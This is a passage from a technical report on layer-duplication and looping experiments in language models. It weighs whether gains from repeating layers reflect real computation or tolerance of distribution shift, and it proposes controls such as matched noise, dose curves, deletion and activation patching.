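Duplication added 1.14 points, and the first round of fine-tuning added 6.02. Ng gives no score for the 72B model fine-tuned in the same way without the repeated layers, so those layers may have contributed a lot to the later gains or nothing. He also says that some entrants were evidently training on the leaderboard's test questions. He does not say that these four models were trained that way, but the practice makes any fine-tuned model's score on that leaderboard harder to trust.

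Ng suspects that the fine-tuning mainly repaired the junction where the model re-enters the repeated block, and he proposes training only the two layers on either side of it. For (2, 7), layers 2 and 6 would get separate, trainable copies, while layers 3 to 5 would run twice from shared weights. He had not tested the idea when he published it.

Training only two layers would be a useful experiment. If it produced most of the gain from full fine-tuning, the junction was probably lowering the model's score, even for the best block in the sweep. That would support the tolerance reading's explanation of the damage, whatever it implied about circuits.

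The repair could only be partial, however, because the proposal doesn't directly address the shift at the exit point. At the junction, making the stream look like ordinary input to layer 2 would also require layer 6 to cancel what layers 2 to 5 had just added, which would erase the result of the first pass. And two layers have plenty of capacity to learn something new. Seven extra layers took Qwen2-72B from 72 to 78 billion parameters, so two would hold about 1.7 billion.

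### Training existing models to loop

A model trained to loop from the start has no such junction problem, because its layers process repeated states throughout training. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one from scratch, Huginn-0125, on 800 billion tokens, repeating a block 32 times on average. Its success shows that looping can work, but the model never had an unlooped version whose computation a sweep could reveal.

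*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) converted existing models instead. For TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, it kept layers 0 to 3 as an opening section, looped layers 10 to 17 as a block, kept layers 18 to 21 as a closing section, and dropped layers 4 to 9. On every pass, a trained linear map combines the block's previous output with the output of the opening section, so each pass receives information from the original input.

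They then trained the looped model and the ordinary one on the same 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, in the same order. They did the same with OLMo, another model with about a billion parameters. In these results, the looped models had trained with an average of 32 passes:

| | TinyLlama, GSM8K | TinyLlama, MATH | OLMo, GSM8K | OLMo, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
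| Trained without looping | 26.6 | 24.0 | 35.3 | 25.1 |
| Trained to loop, run with 1 pass | 5.6 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| Trained to loop, run with 32 passes | 45.0 | 27.1 | 51.6 | 29.3 |

The second row is the control that SOLAR lacks. The looped model scored 43.4 points higher on GSM8K than the original TinyLlama, but training without looping accounts for 25.0 of those points. The other 18.4 are good evidence that looping helped. Formatting is unlikely to explain them, because McLeish and colleagues used a lenient scoring rule for GSM8K to avoid that problem.

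Models trained on the same text can still use different amounts of computation. With 32 passes through eight layers, plus the other eight layers, the looped model runs 264 layers per token, 12 times as many as TinyLlama normally runs. A version trained with an average of four passes uses less computation and still scored 38.0 when run with four, which takes 40 layers per token. When McLeish and colleagues also compared models at equal training compute, the looped models did about as well as the ordinary ones at small budgets and kept improving after the ordinary ones levelled off.

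The size of the advantage depends on the training text. With only mathematical text, the version trained with four passes and run with 32 beat the ordinary TinyLlama by 11.3 points on GSM8K. With a mixture of general and mathematical text, the lead was 5.8 points. Much of the gain from looping in the first case could evidently come from better data.

The mixture experiment also roughly shows how much damage training on general text can repair. Before the mixture, McLeish and colleagues added a "healing" period of 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text. This raised the looped model's score on ARC Challenge from 32.7 to 37.7, but the ordinary model's only from 35.2 to 36.5. The looped model had more to recover, as we would expect after such changes to its layers, though some of the damage presumably came from dropping six layers and not from looping.

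Training can also change which layers work well when looped. In Ng's arithmetic map of Qwen2-72B, scores fell when the repeated block extended past about 75% of the model's depth. The block that McLeish and colleagues chose for TinyLlama after a small search extends to 82% of its depth, and it works well after training. This fits the idea that late layers do badly in a sweep because of distribution shift. The comparison is loose, because the two models are very different and TinyLlama had layers removed.

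### Better looping, worse single passes

Shen, Zhao and Li (2026), in *One Model, Two Paths*, used a design closer to a duplication sweep. Their model has eight layers and 134 million parameters. The looped path repeats the middle four layers once, which is configuration (2, 6), with shared weights and no extra components. They gave each training method the same total number of layer evaluations, so the looped model got fewer updates than the ordinary one. The table shows the loss on new text, where lower is better:

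| Training | Single pass | Middle layers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 3.638 | not reported |
| Looped only | 3.810 | 3.629 |
| Both, with 5% of the weight on the single pass | 3.674 | 3.632 |
| Looped first, then ordinary | 3.639 | 3.844 |

Looped training reached a loss 0.009 lower than ordinary training, or about 0.9% lower perplexity. It also raised the perplexity of a single pass by 19%. The layers had therefore changed a good deal, so the gain in the looped path is weak evidence about what they did before this training.

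The last row shows the opposite problem in models that first learned to loop, then went back to ordinary training. By the end, repeating the middle layers raised the loss by 0.204 compared with a single pass, about 23 times the benefit of 0.009. If larger models are similar, differences between blocks in an untrained sweep could easily come mostly from this damage. But a model this small may have little use for extra depth, so the ratio could be very different in a model with 70 billion parameters.

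The third row is more encouraging for studying the original layers. With 5% of the weight on the single pass, the model kept two-thirds of the looped gain with only a fifth of the harm to the single pass, so most of the rewriting was apparently unnecessary. Shen and colleagues went further by training the single pass to match a frozen copy of the original model. In their main test, this kept the single pass within a small preset margin of ordinary training while still improving the looped path, but the result did not hold on Wikipedia text. Even if the single pass matches the original's predictions, each layer may not still do its original job.

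### Training can install a new procedure

A gain after training does not show that the original layers already contained the computation responsible for it. The clearest case is LLaMA Pro, a model expansion method that *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) uses as a baseline. LLaMA Pro inserts copies of existing layers, initialised to add nothing at first, and then trains only these new layers. Before training, the expanded model performs as the original did and gets no effect from a second pass through the copied layers, so training has to build whatever they eventually contribute.

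In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) looped layers 6 to 17 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained the loop to carry out a new procedure. The task gives the model a scrambled list of rules, such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve", and asks where a chain ends after a given number of steps. During training, Shapiro graded the state after every pass, so for a chain starting from Ben, the first pass had to produce Max and the second Eve.

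The model learned to take one step per pass and kept doing so when Shapiro graded only the final answers. Accuracy stayed at 70% or above up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the length at which he had graded the steps. Training produced this behavior, which looks very much like a reasoning circuit because a second pass takes the reasoning one step further. The skill also hardly transferred to versions of the same task in ordinary prose until Shapiro trained on those too, which would be surprising if he had only unlocked an existing general ability to follow chains.

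Shapiro scored 84.0% when he trained the whole looped block, about 180 million parameters. He scored almost the same, 83.8%, when he froze the original weights and trained an adapter with 6 million new ones, made up of low-rank corrections to the block's weight matrices and a bridge at the re-entry point. Training can therefore create a new procedure even when the original weights are frozen and the adapter is small. What the adapter is trained on also matters.

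### Why a small adapter on general text is more informative

The most informative training would correct the distribution shift without teaching the model anything about the test. A small adapter trained on general text comes closer to this than full fine-tuning, because the adapter can learn less new computation and general text puts less pressure on it to do so.

The simplest adapter would sit at the re-entry point and apply one linear map to each token's stream:

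```
adapted state = A · h(j) + b
```

Here A is a matrix and b a vector, and all the original weights stay frozen. Such a map could restore the average direction that keeps feed-forward units quiet, or turn down features that the first pass made too strong. By itself, it cannot move information between tokens or carry out several dependent steps. If it turned a harmful repeat into a helpful one, the frozen layers would have to be performing most of the useful computation. The low-rank corrections in Shapiro's adapter are much more flexible, because they change the calculations inside every layer of the loop.

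General text matters because it mostly trains the adapter to predict ordinary words, not to do the test task. Training on arithmetic problems would reinforce anything that produces right answers, including a new method of calculation. If training on general text raised the arithmetic score more than it did in an unlooped model with a similar adapter, the gain would most likely come from the original layers. This isn't certain, since web pages contain some arithmetic. The adapter might also learn to suppress the second pass, which would bring a harmful block's delta back to zero without making the block useful.

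A small adapter may be unable to correct a complicated mismatch, so a repeated block that still doesn't help could contain useful computation that the adapter couldn't recover. Full fine-tuning corrects far more of the mismatch, so if the model with the repeated block still doesn't outperform an equally trained ordinary model, repeating that block probably has little benefit.

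## Controls that can separate shift from computation

A delta compares a duplicated model only with the original, and those two models differ both in the computation they perform and in the states their layers receive. A control adds a third model that shares one of these differences but not the other. Many of the controls below work by changing a single vector. In configuration (i, j), layer j receives

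```
original model:     h(j)
duplicated model:   h(j) + s,   where s = F(h(j))
```

and s is the update from the second pass. An experimenter can rescale s, replace it, or correct the states on either side of it.

All of these controls require questions that were not used to choose the block. Otherwise, a block that won a sweep partly by luck would also beat its controls by luck.

### Rescaling the stream

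The simplest control rescales the residual stream to its ordinary length. At the exit point, the experimenter multiplies h(j) + s by ‖h(j)‖/‖h(j) + s‖, so layer j receives a vector of ordinary length. At the re-entry point, the experimenter multiplies h(j) by ‖h(i)‖/‖h(j)‖.

If the residual stream's extra length causes the damage, rescaling the stream should remove the cold regions of the map and keep the gains. If rescaling changes little, that rules out length but does not favour either shift or computation as the explanation, because the stream's direction is still unfamiliar. Rescaling will probably change little in a pre-norm model, where sublayers hardly respond to length.

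Rescaling at the re-entry point can mislead because it also strengthens the second pass. Suppose h(j) is twice as long as h(i). Rescaling leaves the update from layer i's attention sublayer unchanged but halves the length of the stream it is added to, which doubles the update's relative weight in later computation.

A useful companion test scales the original model's residual stream at layer j by ‖h(j) + s‖/‖h(j)‖, without a second pass. Any change in score then comes only from the change in the stream's norm.

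### Why random noise is a weak match

The next control replaces s with a random vector of the same length at every token. If the mechanism reading is right, the gains should disappear. If the tolerance reading is right, the random vector should do the most harm at the layers where duplication does the most harm.

Random noise can be a poor control because much of it barely changes a trained model's output. Stefan Heimersheim, in *Interim research report* (2024), rotated the residual stream near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions and found that the next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. He calls such a flat region an activation plateau, and he found none around artificial starting vectors.

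In the earlier worked example, a stream of length 10 receives two identical updates of length 4, and the second pass turns the exit state by only 17 degrees. Random noise of that size might do almost nothing at any depth. The resulting flat map would look like evidence against the tolerance reading, even if the real second pass did serious damage by pushing in directions that later layers respond to. But Heimersheim disturbed only the last token of each text, and noise at every token would probably do more.

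Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how much direction matters in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They turned the stream a towards a perpendicular unit vector d while keeping its length constant:

```
a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·d
```

They increased the angle α until the stream near the end of the model had changed by a set amount. Directions taken from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as gender, needed slightly less rotation than mixtures of two such directions. By their fitted formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger. Individual directions differed much more from one another. The most sensitive was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least, measured by the effect on next-token probabilities.

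Tuomi found a similar contrast in Phi-2, where noise along the direction that keeps feed-forward units inactive did 8 to 42 times as much damage as equally strong noise along a random direction. A fair replacement for s must therefore match the statistics of its direction as well as its length.

### Noise with the second pass's statistics

To make a better match, the experimenter records s over a large sample of general text and draws noise with the same mean and covariance. The covariance describes how much s varies along each direction and which directions vary together. The noise should also point along the stream, or against it, to the same extent as s:

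```
n = (s·ĥ)·ĥ + ‖s⊥‖·r
```

Here ĥ is the direction of h(j), and s⊥ is the part of s perpendicular to it. The experimenter draws the unit vector r, which is also perpendicular to ĥ, from the recorded statistics. The noisy stream then has exactly the same length as the duplicated stream and has turned by the same angle.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports that noise built from the differences between artificial activations with realistic covariance changed the output more than isotropic noise, which has no preferred direction. It changed the output about as much as differences between real activations did, so covariance explains most of the gap between isotropic noise and real differences.

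They also found a flaw in Heimersheim's earlier comparison of directions, which had pushed each activation towards another one. This subtracts part of the original activation, and much of the effect came from that subtraction. A duplication control can have the same flaw if the experimenter replaces h(j) with a random state instead of adding noise to it. The control then loses the result of the first pass and looks worse than duplication for that reason alone.

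Even noise with the right covariance may leave the model in a more fragile state than a real update of the same size would, which would make the real second pass look special when it isn't. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations that were built to share statistical and geometric properties with real ones but still lacked the plateaus that surround real activations.

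#### Thresholds and depth

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions of the residual stream where small changes hardly affect the output, surrounded by boundaries where small changes affect it strongly. The regions become more defined as models grow and as training continues.

If damage has thresholds like these, it may not increase smoothly with the size of the shift. Adding one layer to a repeated block might move the exit state only slightly but still push it across a threshold, making the score fall steeply. This weakens the argument from GLM-4.7, where Ng inferred the edge of a circuit from gains that collapsed when the block grew by one layer. It is also a reason to test noise at several sizes, such as 0.5, 1 and 2 times the length of s.

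Two studies suggest that noise of the same size can also do different amounts of harm at different depths, even without a second pass. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, found that plateaus get flatter and their boundaries sharper as more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. Freezing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus, whereas freezing the attention outputs had little effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that a disturbed stream turns back towards its original direction over the following layers.

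The experimenter should add noise at the exit point of every configuration and map the resulting scores. If this noise map predicts which blocks, when repeated, improve performance on new questions, it supports the view that the sweep measures tolerance to distribution shift. If it reproduces only the losses at the edges of the sweep, something else must explain the gains in the interior.

### Borrowing the update from another question

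A real update has structure that noise lacks, so another control takes the update s from a different question and adds it at the corresponding token. If the second pass does computation specific to the current question, only that question's own update should help. If an update from another question helps just as much, the gain has little to do with the question's content.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used both borrowed states and noise. They studied an early-training dip in Pythia models' performance on a task with two names. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John and ends as John is handing someone a drink. The correct next word is Mary, but during the dip the models prefer John.

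In the 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the stream from a prompt that had a different name there. Mary's logit had trailed John's by 0.753, and the replacement improved the difference by 0.953. A random vector of the same length improved it by 0.920. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from destroying the old state rather than from the contents of the new one. Without the random vector as a control, they could have attributed the improvement to those contents.

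Borrowed states can also do harm themselves, because they carry the other prompt's content. To avoid introducing a competing name, Dahiya and Blondin ran a later test in which they replaced the output of each selected attention head with its average output over many prompts without a repeated name. These prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts.

A duplication experiment would have the same problem, because an update borrowed from another cube-root question might add digits of the wrong answer and so lower the score. Averaging s over many questions removes those digits but keeps whatever the second pass does to every question, such as making the model finish its numbers or write in plain text. If the average update produced the whole gain, the second pass would not be working out individual answers. Using the average update would therefore directly test whether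 formatting explains the Devstral result.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested whether a repair was specific to the question it was computed from. Rewording multiple-choice questions caused a model to get some of them wrong, and the experimenters computed the difference between the model's internal state on the clean question and on the reworded one. Restoring that difference repaired 16 of 37 failures. Differences borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts, and random directions in none of 148. If random directions had been the only control, the whole effect would have seemed specific to the individual question.

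### Changing the dose

Instead of replacing the second update, the experimenter can add only a fraction λ of it:

```
exit state = h(j) + λ·s
```

The original model has λ = 0, and ordinary duplication has λ = 1. With one extra pass, the averaging in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* corresponds to λ = ½.

A dose curve can reveal benefits that a single delta hides. Suppose the benefit grows in proportion to λ and the damage grows with its square. The invented blocks from the start of the report then have these deltas:

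| Benefit and damage at full dose | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| 10 and 10 | +1.9 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 12 and 15 | +2.1 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

The block with the largest benefit ranks last at full dose but first at a quarter dose, where damage that grows with the square of λ has almost vanished. If the mechanism reading is right, the blocks that do the most useful work should rank highest at small doses. If the tolerance reading is right, the differences between blocks should mostly disappear at small doses, because every block has much the same benefit.

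Two further settings help to interpret the curve. The first, λ = −½, subtracts half of the second update, s. A disturbance that only turns near misses into correct answers should help about as often whether the update is added or subtracted, while useful computation should help only when added. The second setting replaces s with the first pass's update, F(h(i)), which amplifies the first result without computing anything new. If this works as well as the second pass, there is no reason to think the model reasoned twice.

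Real damage may not grow with the square of the dose, particularly if the model has plateaus. A useful update could have no effect until it passes a threshold, and halving it may not halve the computation it performs. Small doses also produce small deltas, which take many more questions to measure. Trying every dose for every block would make false positives more likely, so the experimenter should fix the doses in advance.

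### Deleting the block that helped

One control is to delete the same block and test the model on the same questions. If the mechanism reading is correct, the tasks that gain most from duplication should also lose most from deletion, after accounting for general damage. The tolerance reading does not require this task-by-task match.

Deleting the block's first update also causes distribution shift. Replacing the update with its average over general text causes less, because the average keeps the constant directions that later layers rely on.

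If deleting a block improves performance, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the block suppresses right answers. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that impaired models' language and then tried to undo the impairment by removing a direction from the residual stream after every block. Removing random directions worked in 21 of 27 cases in one set of impairments and 22 of 27 in another, so an intervention can undo a problem without acting on its cause. A duplication study that reports a gain from deletion should compare it with the effect of removing other blocks, or random directions, of similar size.

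### Comparing blocks that do equal damage

To allow for general damage, the experimenter groups blocks that raise the model's loss, or prediction error, on ordinary text by about the same amount. The quantity of interest is

```
excess = delta of the block
         − average delta of other blocks with the same rise in loss
```

If general tolerance explains the map, the excesses should be noise, so a block with a high excess on one set of arithmetic questions should have no advantage on another. If mechanism explains it, some blocks should keep a positive excess on new arithmetic questions but not on emotion ratings.

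Rajkiran Panuganti's *CircuitProbe* provides some indirect evidence that general properties matter. It predicts good blocks from as few as ten passages of any text, partly by looking for places where neighbouring layers change the stream by similar amounts. Comparing activations on reasoning problems with those on general text worked only marginally better than simple anomaly detection. If ordinary text is enough to find the good blocks, their advantage is probably not specific to reasoning. But Panuganti designed the scoring after examining blocks already known to help, and even then the best block in Phi-4 ranked only sixth of 114 on the relevant score.

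Equal damage on general text does not guarantee equal damage on every task. In a sweep of Qwen2.5-7B, Panuganti found that configuration (23, 26) kept the reasoning score at 100% but cut the maths score by 33.1%. An excess on one task can therefore mean that a block does unusually little harm to that task, rather than helping it. Adding noise at the same exit point can help separate these explanations, because it should show which tasks are fragile there.

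The choice of text also affects the result. When Tuomi removed the reference direction at layer 16 of Phi-2, the loss rose by 0.94 where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain and by 0.04 where they were nearly certain. Averaging over easy text could hide a block's harmful effect, so the experimenter should also group blocks by their effect on difficult tokens.

### Fitting a small map on general text

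The experimenter can fit a small re-entry map by matching statistics directly rather than training it to predict words, so the map cannot learn the test.

Let μ(i) and Σ(i) be the mean and covariance of the states that layer i receives on ordinary text, and μ(j) and Σ(j) the same for layer j. The re-entry map would be

```
z = μ(i) + A·(h(j) − μ(j)),   with A·Σ(j)·Aᵀ = Σ(i)
```

After this map, the states entering the second pass have the same mean and covariance as layer i's usual input. Many matrices A meet this condition, and some would scramble the features, so the safest choice is the A that moves the states least.

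The experimenter then runs the block on z but adds its update, F(z), to the original h(j), so the map cannot erase the first pass's result. A second map at the exit point adjusts the mean and covariance of h(j) + F(z) to match those of h(j).

Fitting the exit map to reproduce h(j) for each text would be a mistake, because the best-fitting map undoes the second pass.

If distribution shift explains the sweep results, the two maps should help most in the cold regions and make blocks more alike. If useful computation explains them, differences between blocks should remain, and some cold blocks may turn warm. Applying the same correction to matched noise provides a baseline, since the maps themselves might change the score.

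Matching the mean and covariance does not guarantee that each state is in-distribution, because two distributions can share both and still differ in shape. The exit map might also shrink the directions in which the second pass added useful information.

### Checking the location by patching

Activation patching tests where the original model computes its answer, which none of the controls so far shows. It works by copying internal states between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for 17 × 6 and another for 17 × 8. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the final token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. If the copy is made at an early layer, the model should still answer 102. Once the copied state contains the result, the model should answer 136. The layer where the answer changes shows where the result reaches the final token.

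If the sweep locates a mechanism, the switch should occur inside the block it identifies, or at least depend on that block's output. If the sweep instead measures how well layers tolerate shifted inputs, there is no reason for the switch to occur in that block.

Patching can also create unfamiliar states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured this divergence in three common intervention methods. They explain it with an example in which natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at the top gives a point √2·r from the centre, outside the disc. Copying a whole stream vector avoids mixing coordinates within that vector, but its combination with the other tokens' streams may still be unnatural.

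#### A useful result by an unnatural route

Divergence does not always matter, because later layers may ignore the directions in which a state is unusual. Grant and colleagues show when it does matter using a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if their total activity is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input from class B makes the network classify it as A. But for one of the two class B inputs, all the activity then comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural input, so the intervention produces the expected answer by a route the network never normally uses.

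This problem affects duplication as well as patching. A second pass might switch on feed-forward units that ordinary text never activates at that layer. The resulting gain could be real without being evidence of how the original model reaches its answers. To check, the experimenter could list the units that are active in the second pass but never on a large sample of ordinary text, then silence them. If the gain disappears, it depended on computation that the original model does not normally perform.

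Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves states from natural ones. They also recommend testing the intervention in many contexts, since a change that looks harmless in one can alter behaviour in another. Where possible, an experimenter can also look for a real input that causes the same change. Tuomi did this by feeding Phi-2 a single repeated token, which diluted the reference direction and switched on many feed-forward units without editing the stream.

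#### Different training runs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss the same problem for methods that remove words from a text to see which ones a classifier relies on. They agree that, for a single trained model, removing the words is what lowered its confidence. But they object that training never taught the model how to respond to the altered text, so its response depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights. For example, if a classifier has never seen the special token that replaces a missing word, its prediction for that token is largely accidental.

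A layer's response to re-entry could be an accident of training. An experimenter could test this by repeating a sweep on models trained with different random seeds. Dahiya and Blondin used nine variants of Pythia 160M that differ in seed, data order or starting weights. If the best block to repeat changes from run to run while patching finds the computation at a constant depth, the sweep is not locating that computation. If the two move together, that supports the mechanism reading.

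Hase and colleagues address the shift by including altered texts in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The equivalent for duplication is to train the model with repeated layers, but that changes the layers under study.

### A model with known computing layers

The cleanest test would run a sweep on a model in which the experimenter had chosen in advance which layers compute the answer. For example, the experimenter could train a model on chains of rules like Shapiro's and let attention reach the rules only in layers 4 to 6, so that no other layer could look up a rule. The experimenter would separately train layers 9 to 11 to tolerate noise in their input.

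If the sweep measures computation, repeating layers 4 to 6 should have an effect that repeating other layers does not. If it measures tolerance of distribution shift, the score should drop least when layers 9 to 11 run twice. Testing a second model with the two positions swapped would rule out depth as the explanation.

Another advantage of this task is that a successful second pass can produce a predictable wrong answer. Suppose the chain runs from Ben to Max to Eve to Tom, and the question asks for the person two steps from Ben. If repeating layers 4 to 6 makes the model look up one rule too many, it should answer Tom instead of Eve. Distribution shift could cause many kinds of error, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the person exactly one step further on.

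In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) studied models partway towards this design. They started with shallow models and repeatedly inserted copies of middle layers during training. At 1.7 billion parameters, a model grown with the better of two methods scored 48.0 on simple reasoning tasks, compared with 34.6 for an ordinary model of the same depth. Repeating a middle block of a grown model at test time then raised accuracy on some of these tasks by up to a factor of two, although the model had never been trained with loops.

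Kapl and colleagues knew which layers had begun as copies, but not which layers computed each answer. Both computation and distribution shift can explain their result. The copied layers may have learned steps that are worth repeating, but layers that began as copies of their neighbours should also process each other's hidden states unusually well, so repeating them should cause less shift.

In their work on plateaus, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested their sensitivity measure on a toy model whose true features they knew. The measure identified those features, and the signal faded as they rotated the test directions away from the features. If duplication sweeps succeeded in a similar test, heatmaps of large models would be easier to trust, though a model built for the test would probably have neater boundaries than one trained on ordinary text.

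### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter tests three blocks of a 40-layer model on 1,000 new arithmetic questions. All the numbers here are invented. The results are changes in percentage points from the original model, and each noise result is an average over many draws.

| Measurement | (14, 18) | (22, 26) | (28, 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duplication | +4 | +4 | −3 |
| Isotropic noise | 0 | +1 | −1 |
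| Noise with the second pass's covariance | −1 | +3 | −9 |
| Update borrowed from another question | −2 | +3 | −10 |
| Average of blocks with equal damage on general text | −1 | +3 | −9 |
| Duplication after fitting both maps | +5 | +4 | +5 |
| Covariance noise after fitting both maps | 0 | +3 | −1 |

If duplication changes about 100 of the 1,000 answers, chance alone moves the score by about one point, so a one-point difference is weak evidence of a real effect.

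A sweep would show about the same gain for (14, 18) and (22, 26). Isotropic noise barely distinguishes them, but the more closely matched controls do. For (22, 26), noise with matching covariance, updates from other questions, and other blocks that do equal damage all produce gains of 3 points. Most of its gain evidently needs no computation about the question, so the experimenter should check the original answers for near misses or formatting errors.

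For (14, 18), the same disturbances lower the score slightly. Repeating this block raises the score 5 points more than repeating equally damaging blocks, and a 5-point gain remains after correcting the shift. The second pass is therefore probably doing something useful with each question. If emotion ratings showed no similar excess, the benefit would also look specific to arithmetic. Patching would still be needed to show that the original model computes its answers in this block.

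The sweep would colour block (28, 34) blue, so an experimenter who followed up only the red blocks would miss it, although its second pass may be at least as useful. Matched noise lowers the score by 9 points and duplication lowers it by only 3, an excess of 6 for duplication. After the two maps correct part of the shift, duplication raises the score by 5 points, while noise still doesn't raise it.

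### Which studies used which controls

Published sweeps have used several of these controls, though often at only a few blocks or in one model. The table also includes checks for chance results, which are useful but cannot separate shift from computation.

| Study | Control or check | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Independent and larger tests, to check for luck | One block of Qwen2-72B; 397 configurations of Qwen3.5-27B |
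| xlayn | Fuller tests, to check for luck | One block of Devstral-24B |
| Austin's Nerdy Things | Repeated runs of the same test | Qwen3-4B |
| *CircuitProbe* | Larger test, to check for luck; general text used to predict good blocks | Six models; nine models |
| *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* | Random noise of equal size; reduced dose | One chosen block in each of three models |
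| Chen and colleagues | Fixed stream length; reduced dose | Mainly layers 12 to 15 of Qwen3-1.7B |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Reduced dose; comparison of perplexity with task scores | 17 positions in Qwen3-8B |
| *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* | Deletion of the same blocks | Every block of Qwen3-8B |
| *Transformer Layers as Painters* | Deletion and reordering | Stretches of the middle of Llama 2 7B |
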